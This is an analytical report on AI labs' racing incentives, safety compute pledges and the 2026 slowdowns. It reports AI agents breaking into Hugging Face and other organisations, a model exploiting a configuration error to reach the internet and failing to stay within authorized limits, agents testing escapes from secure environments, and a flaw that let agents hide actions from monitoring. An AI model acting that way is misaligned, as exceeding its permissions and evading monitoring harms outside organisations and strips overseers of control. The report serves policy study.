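Gan assumes that the labs start level and hold their research shares constant, and concedes that visible leads could change the result. The derivation can be extended to a leader by replacing its one-third chance of the prize with a higher chance, p. In Gan's main case, the prize is worth three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, so the hurdle becomes:

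3 × [r + κ × 3p(1 − p) / (1 + 3p)]

The next table assumes two level rivals and a leader that still causes a third of the danger.

| Lead (months) | Chance of winning the prize | Hurdle (a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 37% | 8.2% |
| 6 | 44% | 7.9% |
| 12 | 55% | 7.0% |
| 24 | 75% | 4.6% |

A two-month lead, about what the top lab had in September 2026, makes almost no difference, and a year's lead lowers the hurdle by only about a seventh.

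In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a leader puts every increase in its lead toward safety, because the lab with the highest score always wins and being further ahead than necessary gains it nothing. In Gan's model, each extra month improves a leader's odds of winning nearly as much as it would improve those of a lab level with its rival, so the leader has no spare lead to give up for safety.

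Both models describe part of the real race. A lab that wants to reach a handoff before anyone else needs only to stay ahead, so it can use any extra lead for safety work. A lab competing for customers may gain a little from every extra month of lead. A leader's behavior therefore depends on which goal it is pursuing, and outsiders can't determine that from benchmark results.

A leader may also share some of its discoveries with a laggard to get it to drop out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) finds that such a deal can work even if neither side can verify that the other is complying, but only if the two aren't too close. It is therefore more plausible with a lab several months behind than with the leader's nearest rival. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard's knowledge grows partly by luck, so it may catch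 up with the leader or overtake it. A rival with a fair chance of doing so has less reason to accept a deal.

### Slowing down is different from diverting

The racing hurdle applies to a lab deciding whether to cut research and give the freed compute to customers, so it doesn't show that a lab won't move compute to safety. In Gan's race, safety always gets 5 percent of compute, so cutting research reduces the danger only by giving the safety team more time before each new model arrives. A lab that moves compute to safety also gets more safety research done each month.

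Under Gan's equations for safety learning, moving five percentage points of compute from research to safety would cut cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 1.01 if every lab did it, with a delay of only 0.6 months. That is 64 percent per month of delay, nearly eight times the racing hurdle. If one of the three labs did it and the others changed nothing, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 72 percent. That lab would be better off even if it considered only its own interests, because it loses everything in a catastrophe.

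Larger diversions remove less risk per month but can still be worthwhile. Raising safety's share from 25 to 30 percent, which completes a halving of the research share, removes about 10 percent a month, just above the hurdle. If full-speed risk is 25 percent, the first five points moved to safety remove about 13 percent a month, but the last five remove only 2 percent. That last step would be worthwhile only with the weaker contest that Gan fits to that level of risk.

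These figures are too good to take at face value. If they were right, selfish labs would already spend far more than 5 percent of their compute on safety. Perhaps labs think the danger is lower, doubt that extra safety research works this well, or respond to pressures that the model leaves out. For example, the labs' payoff in the model doesn't include revenue from customers, so a lab free to choose would first move compute from serving customers to safety, which wouldn't lower its payoff. Gan fixes the safety share partly to prevent this.

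Extra safety can also encourage labs to speed up. When Gan gives safety a 10 percent share at every lab, taken from the share that serves customers, the labs raise their research share from 50 to 59 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 67.5 percent, but the same equations give 65 percent if the labs keep their old pace. When safety research becomes more productive instead, the labs' faster pace cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk. A leader that diverts compute to safety and then speeds up because of the added safety would lose some of the benefit in the same way.

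### Which predictions hold up?

The most reliable prediction is that a lab acting alone will do less for safety than a common rule would require. This holds whenever labs share the danger, whatever the value of κ. But the size of the shortfall depends on κ, so the 33-fold gap between Gan's two hurdles is at most an illustration.

A lab's values can narrow the gap. The models mostly assume that labs care only about their own payoff. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms cared about the harm to everyone else. In Gan's model, a lab that counted other labs' losses as its own would have a hurdle of 2.75 percent a month instead of 8.3 percent. But that is 11 times the hurdle under the common rule, because the lab would still want the prize.

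Adding close rivals makes restraint harder in most versions of these models. The exceptions are versions in which each team knows only its own strength or each new lab adds its own danger. A leader facing one serious rival should find restraint easier than a leader facing four, though how much easier varies between models.

The claim that a lead increases safety is less secure. A very large lead helps in most of the models, but a small one may help in proportion to its size, barely matter, or make the race more dangerous, depending on how the prize works and how the rival reacts. Leads the size of those measured in 2026 give little assurance that the leading lab will be careful.

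The models give even less support to the claim that competition prevents a lab from moving research labor to safety. In the models by Armstrong et al. and Jensen et al., developers can trade speed for safety directly, and a leader with enough of an advantage does so. In Gan's model, even a lab with no lead gains from moving the first few percentage points of its compute to safety. The strongest case for racing is in Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the danger is low enough that no firm would hold back for long. A leader that believes the danger is low will probably race, but a lab with the same belief and no rivals would also see little reason to wait.

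## Have labs kept promises to put resources into safety?

In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to alignment. Six people familiar with the team at the center of that promise later told Fortune that it never got anywhere near that amount. Since then, the leading labs have mostly promised procedures instead of resources, and have tied some of those promises to what their rivals do. In 2026 they did move staff and compute to safety, quickly and with some sacrifice, but most of the moves they described went to security and monitoring, and much less went to alignment research.

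### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. A new team under Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of compute. OpenAI was therefore promising to put automated research labor into safety before that labor existed.

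AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as writing that 20 percent was "not a small amount". But the pledge covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company's compute kept growing. The schedule was also unclear. Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) cites a source who said nobody told the team whether it would get 20 percent or 5 percent in each of the four years. The table shows what share of all the compute OpenAI used over the four years each reading would be, at two assumed growth rates.

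| Reading of the pledge | Compute doubles every 12 months | Compute doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 amount, every year | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| 5% of the July 2023 amount, every year | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Even the highest of these figures is slightly below the roughly 4 percent of total compute that Anthropic now seems to use for safety. The pledge covered more compute if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

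According to Kahn's sources, the team got far less than a steady 20 percent, however that figure is interpreted. Its compute came from the regular budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets, but executives routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. One source said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

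Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman thanked him in a joint reply and said safety work had to keep pace with the stakes of each new model. They favored testing models in development over theoretical work on future ones. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's questions about the missing compute.

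This evidence comes from one side, and all the sources were anonymous. OpenAI also made the pledge to the problem and not only to the team, so safety work elsewhere in the company could count toward it. The pledge still had three years to run, and the team thought it possible that OpenAI would provide 1 or 2 percent a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. Nobody could therefore prove in 2024 that OpenAI had broken its word. But OpenAI weakened that defense by closing the team it had called its "chief basic research bet" on the problem. The company doesn't seem to have published how much compute it has used under the pledge.

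### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic used to promise that it would reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and that it would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that promise in February 2026. The old promise didn't depend on which developer was ahead, though Anthropic could always change it by rewriting the policy.

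The current text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still commits the company to a delay when it is in the lead. It will hold back development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Two conditions have to hold first:

- **A highly capable model.** Anthropic has such a model or is about to. The model must be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI must have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.
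- **No close competitor.** Anthropic has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model".

Anthropic is promising to use its lead for safety, but at the leads measured in 2026 the promise requires nothing. Anthropic told investors in November that it may soon meet the first condition, the test of doubled progress. But OpenAI was within two months of Anthropic on public benchmarks, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that nobody else was close. The policy gives no number for a "significant" lead, and Anthropic itself decides whether it has one.

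The first condition has also become harder to meet. In July, Anthropic clarified that the condition isn't met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would have been far slower without the tools.

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), adds another reason: the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one could force a very costly pause.

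The collective action argument is about stopping development, and it is much weaker against moving a small share of compute to safety. In Gan's model, a lab that moves a tenth of its research compute to safety loses about 18 days over the takeoff period, which is hardly enough for a reckless rival to take the lead.

Other clauses depend on rivals in different ways:

| Lab | What rivals do | What the lab does |
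|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All competitors with highly capable models can show that they contain catastrophic risk | Matches or exceeds their safety, and delays until it can |
| Anthropic | One competitor has a clearly better safeguard at a similar or lower cost | Makes a significant effort to match it, but doesn't have to delay |
| OpenAI | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its own requirements |
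| Google | Other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards | May judge that its own release adds little misuse risk |

One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment in the first row. But Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and in April it added a note that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. If it goes ahead mainly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report.

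OpenAI's clause dates from April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it immediately, though the clause has more conditions than the criticism might suggest. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". A rival's release triggers the clause, so a rival that used a dangerous model only for its own research wouldn't trigger it.

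OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version with this clause, seems to have still been in force in September 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, but its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the 2025 update. It is unclear whether OpenAI will keep the clause in the rewrite.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that some measures protect society only if all relevant organizations adopt them. Google considers rivals' safeguards when deciding whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, and it may compare its security with theirs. But its criteria for deployment safeguards on models that could automate AI research don't mention rivals. Those safeguards apply to releases and high-risk internal use, and Google doesn't require them before developing a model further.

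None of these clauses requires a lab to set aside compute or staff for alignment, or to move any agents to safety research. They also wouldn't prevent a lab from moving thousands of agents there.

### What labs moved in 2026

OpenAI made the most resource-intensive change that anyone has quantified. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. In August, OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring added about 20 percent in compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

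It isn't clear what the 20 percent is measured against. If it applied to all capability research and the lab had a fixed number of chips, a sixth of the research compute would go to monitoring. In Gan's model, a permanent cut of that size delays a lab by about a month over the takeoff period. That is more than the lab would lose by doubling its safety compute from 5 to 10 percent of the total. OpenAI accepted this overhead with no guarantee that its rivals would do the same.

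Monitoring catches an agent that misbehaves but doesn't make the next model less likely to misbehave. OpenAI also promised more compute for understanding how its systems reason and act, which is much closer to alignment research than monitoring is. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives no figure for the added compute.

OpenAI also made some capability teams wait, alongside the training pauses it announced that summer. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said researchers' workloads couldn't proceed until they met the new requirements, however long that took. If OpenAI gave the chips this freed to its alignment researchers, it moved computing power from capability work to safety, but it may just as well have given them to other capability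 teams or to customers.

Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers, just under 3 percent of its staff, to work on security, service reliability and user privacy. Security keeps outsiders from stealing a model and helps stop the model from breaking out. The work is useful, but none of it is research on whether a model's goals are the right ones. Since the engineers came from product teams, the move probably meant fewer new features and somewhat less revenue, with little effect on the pace of Anthropic's capability research.

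Anthropic (2026) introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap in February, a list of goals that it publicly grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. Examples include ambitious security projects, better attacks on its own safeguards, central records of AI development, and measures to make Claude follow its constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. Only the last is mainly about alignment, and none sets a share of compute or a number of researchers for safety work. By April, Anthropic had launched the security projects and finished a report on data retention.

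Some outside testers told Axios in July that labs gave them days instead of weeks to study a new model before its release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Several groups often had to share one connection with a usage cap, so they couldn't run large tests in time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to access being voluntary, which means testers have to stay on good terms with the labs.

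### Pressures inside a lab

To keep a four-year pledge, a lab has to fund it through sixteen quarterly budgets. In each one, the safety team competes for resources with products that bring in money now and capability projects that may bring in more next year. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only member of the Superalignment team with enough standing inside OpenAI to secure those resources. Five of them said the team's access to chips got worse after November 2023, when he voted to fire Altman and a staff revolt helped bring Altman back. Another said the shortage had existed from the start.

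Revenue matters more in these decisions once a lab has committed to buying large amounts of compute. Anthropic has to pay for its contracted chips whether it uses them to serve customers or to run safety experiments.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public will probably add to the pressure. Investors will see its growth every quarter, and staff who own shares may see them lose value after a bad one. But a listing could also help safety teams. Regulators hold companies accountable for what they tell investors, so a promise of safety compute in a filing would be harder to abandon than one in a blog post.

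Staff who leave can push a lab toward safety or away from it. By the time Fortune's report appeared, OpenAI had lost at least six other safety researchers within months. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he didn't want to contribute to what he saw as a race to build uncontrollable systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him, saying the company was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

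Capability researchers' departures over compute are harder to document, because few people announce that they left to get more chips. But a researcher who loses half of their experiment compute can take their ideas to a rival. The staff revolt over Sam Altman's firing from OpenAI is the clearest evidence that employees can overturn a decision they dislike.

Money also affects what outsiders hear about labs. In 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the vested shares of former employees who criticized it. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company was fixing it. Anthropic's policy now rules out agreements that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns.

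### Unwilling or unable?

OpenAI was able to give the Superalignment team more compute in 2023 and 2024 but was unwilling to. The team was small, OpenAI had the chips, and executives considered and rejected its requests. They may have had good reasons, such as doubts about the research or a shortage of chips for everyone, but they were still choosing between uses for the compute.

Anthropic's case is more mixed. It has made recommendations for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It can't follow some of them alone. For example, it cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers isn't currently possible and will probably need help from the national security community. But Anthropic could pause alone, and has decided that doing so might make the world less safe.

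The events of 2026 show that a lab can shift resources within weeks once it wants to. OpenAI did so after its own agents attacked another company and it needed better controls before it could release or even train its next models. The benefits of alignment research are more distant, and no comparable event has forced a lab to shift resources to it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. If other leaders agree with him, alignment research may get a larger share of resources before an accident forces labs to provide it. No public data yet show that its share has grown.

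### Who could check a new promise?

No frontier lab appears to publish an audited figure for the share of its compute that goes to safety. The closest is Anthropic's own estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in a single week. Gan notes that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Without audited figures, outsiders cannot measure how far any lab is from that target.

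Outside reviewers are starting to gain access to the labs. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The list doesn't include how OpenAI divides its compute. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but the policy sets no compute share for the reviewer to check. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits. OpenAI replies that it is developing safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents.

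Auditing a lab's compute would be feasible but awkward. According to research that Gan cites, cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder because the same experiment can serve both. An auditor would therefore have to rely on the lab's own labels and check a sample of them.

What counts as safety research matters because a lab that has promised a share of its resources to safety has an incentive to count generously. If monitoring counted and OpenAI's monitoring overhead applied to all of its compute, the company could report a safety share of almost 17 percent without giving its alignment researchers any more compute.

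## How do rivals respond when a leading lab slows down?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their research for days or weeks at a time in 2026. Their rivals kept releasing models, agreed in public that progress should be slower, and copied one of the less demanding safety measures. No lab appears to have slowed down because a competitor did, and none clearly sped up to take advantage. In Gan's race model, rivals also barely react to a small slowdown, but one lab's restraint achieves far less than restraint by all labs.

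### What a rival can do

A rival might speed up because first place has come within reach. It would need more chips, and leading labs have few to spare, so it would have to take some from customers or safety research, or rent more at high short-term prices. It would also have to hear about the slowdown early enough to change its plans. If it hears too late, or the slowdown is short, it will probably keep its current pace.

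A rival may slow down too if the leader's pause convinces it that the technology is more dangerous than it thought, or if it depends on copying the leader and now has less to copy. It may also hold back hoping the leader will keep holding back too, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, hopes for something like this between countries. He wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. But Axios reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September that the US can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

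A rival can also copy the safety work without changing anything else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he encourages this by asking recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race toward superintelligence. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. If he is right, a lab that fell to second because it diverted labor to safety would keep some influence over its rivals.

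### One restrained lab out of three

In Gan's race, three evenly matched labs each put 50 percent of their compute into capability research. Gan then holds one lab to a lower share and lets the other two choose the shares that suit them best. The last column below follows from Gan's formula for the contest.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three made the same cut | Restrained lab's chance of winning the prize |
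|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 33% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

In the bottom row, the lab gives up almost all its capability research. Its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of what a common rule would achieve at the same research share.

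Most of this benefit comes from the restrained lab's own halt. Under Gan's equations, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 61 percent even if the rivals stayed at 50 percent, so their slower pace lowers it by only about four more percentage points. The restrained lab finishes about four years after the others and has almost no chance of winning.

If a lab moves only a small part of its research compute to safety, cutting research from 50 to 40 percent, it finishes 1.3 months late and its chance of winning falls from 33 to 31 percent. Each rival's chance rises by about one point, which the model predicts is too little to make rivals change their pace.

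### When rivals speed up instead

A rival in Gan's model reacts to a slowdown only because its own odds of winning have changed. Suppose that every lab keeps a business worth 1 unless there is a catastrophe, and that the winner also gets a prize worth 3:

1. With three level labs, each expects 1 + 3/3 = 2. An extra month of head start adds about 1.7 percentage points to a lab's chance of winning. That is worth 0.05, or 2.5 percent of what the lab expects.
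2. If one lab drops out, the other two have even chances and each expects 2.5. A month now adds 1.9 points, worth 0.056, but this is only about 2.3 percent of what the lab expects.
3. Speed has become less attractive compared with what a catastrophe would destroy, so both remaining labs slow down.

If the prize is worth only 0.5, rivals speed up. A month of head start then raises a lab's expected payoff by 0.75 percent when there are two contenders, compared with 0.71 percent when there are three. A month matters more in a close two-way contest, and because the prize is smaller, the labs have little extra to lose.

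For a small slowdown by one of N level labs, Gan finds that the others slow down if:

prize / business each lab keeps > N × (N − 2)

With two labs, the rival always slows down. With three, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times the business each lab keeps. That threshold rises to eight times with four labs and 15 times with five, so a leader with several close rivals has more reason to fear that they will speed up. Gan's main case, with three labs and a prize worth three times the business, is exactly at the threshold, so rivals don't react to a very small slowdown.

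The condition for rivals to slow down is easier to meet when a lab leaves the race almost entirely. With three labs, the same formula implies that the other two then slow down if the prize is worth more than what each keeps. If the prize is worth twice as much, they slow down when the first lab drops out, although they would speed up if it slowed only slightly.

Nobody has measured this ratio for real labs. The model also assumes that rivals learn nothing about the danger from the leader's decision. That is a serious limitation when a lab has slowed down because its agents attacked another company.

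### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one.

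OpenAI said in the same 18 August post that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Fortune (2026) noted that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests. On 31 August it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it also assigned researchers who normally work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing new features. The reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their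 usual work.

The table sets the main slowdowns beside what rivals did during them or in the following weeks.

| Date | What the lab held back | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: general release of Mythos | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April |
| July | OpenAI: frontier models in research clusters that could run code or reach the internet | Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins on 30 July |
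| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run | Anthropic announced its own pauses on 31 August |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic: cyber evaluations, some training environments and new features | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September |
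| Reported 28 September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Google released four Gemini 4 models by 18 November, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November |
| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | OpenAI proposed shared limits on 30 November |

OpenAI's September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October.

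Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits. OpenAI soon returned to the market, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

OpenAI also moved some resources to safety during these pauses. In August, it gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved research into its new secure environments. In September, while capability training was on hold, it used automated research labor for security work. Teams of agents tried to escape from the new environments and found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed.

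The reviews still found gaps. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

OpenAI said in an August post that new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also said that the 20 percent monitoring overhead applies only to the inference compute it monitors, so the delay should be shorter than the month that the same overhead would cause if applied to all capability research.

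### Anthropic's pretraining delay

Anthropic's last slowdown of the year was more deliberate. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights before starting. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

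The delay came with a shift in staff. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already left capability work for teams handling safety, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees were moving. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expects it to recover some of the lost time.

Anthropic also adopted a rule that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for capability research. Any AI research its strongest agents do in those two weeks must therefore be on safety. This diverts a little automated research labor, and it should set Anthropic back by less than two weeks per model, because older agents can continue the capability work.

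In Gan's model, halting all capability research for six weeks at the start of takeoff delays the finish by only about two weeks. The lab would recover less of the lost time if it halted near the end of takeoff.

### What the labs said to each other

In June, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause AI development globally. It wanted the other leading labs to take part and to show credibly that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call was genuine and thought Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed.

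More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published in July. It called for the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. In *Import AI 467*, Clark lists Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the signatories.

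The statement says companies are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and it doesn't commit any of them to doing so. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In Siegler (2026), *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, a commentator compared the situation in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Unlike those drivers, the labs were free to overtake each other because they had no formal agreement.

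Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower progress to gain an extra year or two for safety. He proposed outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination across the industry, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. By November, OpenAI had named the groups that would do the work. This is the clearest case of a rival copying a safety measure in 2026. The measure slows a lab only if the evaluators find something that makes the lab stop.

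Mark Zuckerberg, the main dissenter from the call for a general slowdown, had still accepted a delay at his own company. On 15 September he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and sets no limit on how fast a lab develops its models. The next day, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with access restricted at first.

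Gan expects the accord to have no effect on the race, because every lab still gains as much from speed as before. In the model, a voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't last either, since each lab would do better by breaking it. A binding limit on research shares would work. So would immediate publication of every capability finding by every lab, because then nobody could get ahead. In practice, though, publication comes with delays, and foreign rivals would also see the findings. Gan notes that regular meetings between the signatories may raise antitrust concerns, which could make even friendly rivals cautious about agreeing to slow down.

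Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, asked Congress to require labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded the same day by proposing shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. As reported in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), none of these replies included a delay to match Anthropic's.

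David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large labs can afford but startups can't. A lab that slows down and asks for a law may meet political resistance as well as competition. Lifland instead objects that a domestic slowdown would be far too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and the US lead over China is much shorter than that.

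### Did anyone gain from the pauses?

Capability rankings don't show an obvious penalty for pausing. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's best public model was slightly behind Anthropic's before the July break-in and slightly ahead in September, after OpenAI's first pause. OpenAI appears to have done worse after the September pause. It had shared first place on the Artificial Analysis index early that month, but Google and then Anthropic took the lead in November.

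The revenue evidence is no clearer. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's annualized revenue was more than $40 billion, and Axios put it near $70 billion in late September. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and the two figures may not measure the same thing. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when both labs paused some of their work. On these figures, OpenAI's growth sped up during its pause, probably because of its new model, Astra, which was already well advanced when the pauses began.

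Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos gave rivals more time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's post, quotes Amodei as writing that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". During the four months that Anthropic held the model back, OpenAI kept first place on Epoch's public index. But Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the same period, and the company could still use Mythos for its own research. The episode shows that a lab can delay a release without losing its business, but it is weaker evidence about how much a lab would lose by slowing its research.

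Investors didn't seem alarmed by the pretraining delay either. In its filing of 26 October, Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month, then raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. The shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of Amodei's second essay. Tech Trenches warns against reading much into the rise, because a major stock index was adding Anthropic that day and index funds had to buy.

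The pauses were too short for any of this evidence to show what they caused. OpenAI's two pauses, one of two weeks and one of 11 days, total 25 days. If all its capability research had stopped for that long, OpenAI would have lost about one point on the Epoch index at the usual pace of progress, which is well within the index's margin of error. Much research continued, so the true loss was probably smaller.

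The pauses also followed accidents, which could themselves affect customers, staff and rivals. Anthropic was dealing with break-ins by its own models when it paused part of its training in August, so its decision isn't evidence that it was following OpenAI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was preparing for the same kind of development elsewhere, Axios reported. A rival with similar agents would have had reason to tighten its controls even if OpenAI had never paused.

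Both labs were holding something back in August and September, so there is no period in which one paused while the other clearly carried on as normal. OpenAI also disclosed its September pause only days before it ended, too late for rivals to reorganize a large training run around it.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc slowdowns. Such pacing would also provide better evidence of how rivals respond. Anthropic's pretraining delay comes closer to this than the earlier pauses because it is longer, didn't follow an accident, and became public while it was under way. Other labs could respond by starting their own training runs earlier. But only Anthropic knows its original start date, and outsiders can't see rivals' schedules, so even a clear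 response might look like an ordinary release in spring 2027.

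## What is lost if the lab does fall behind?

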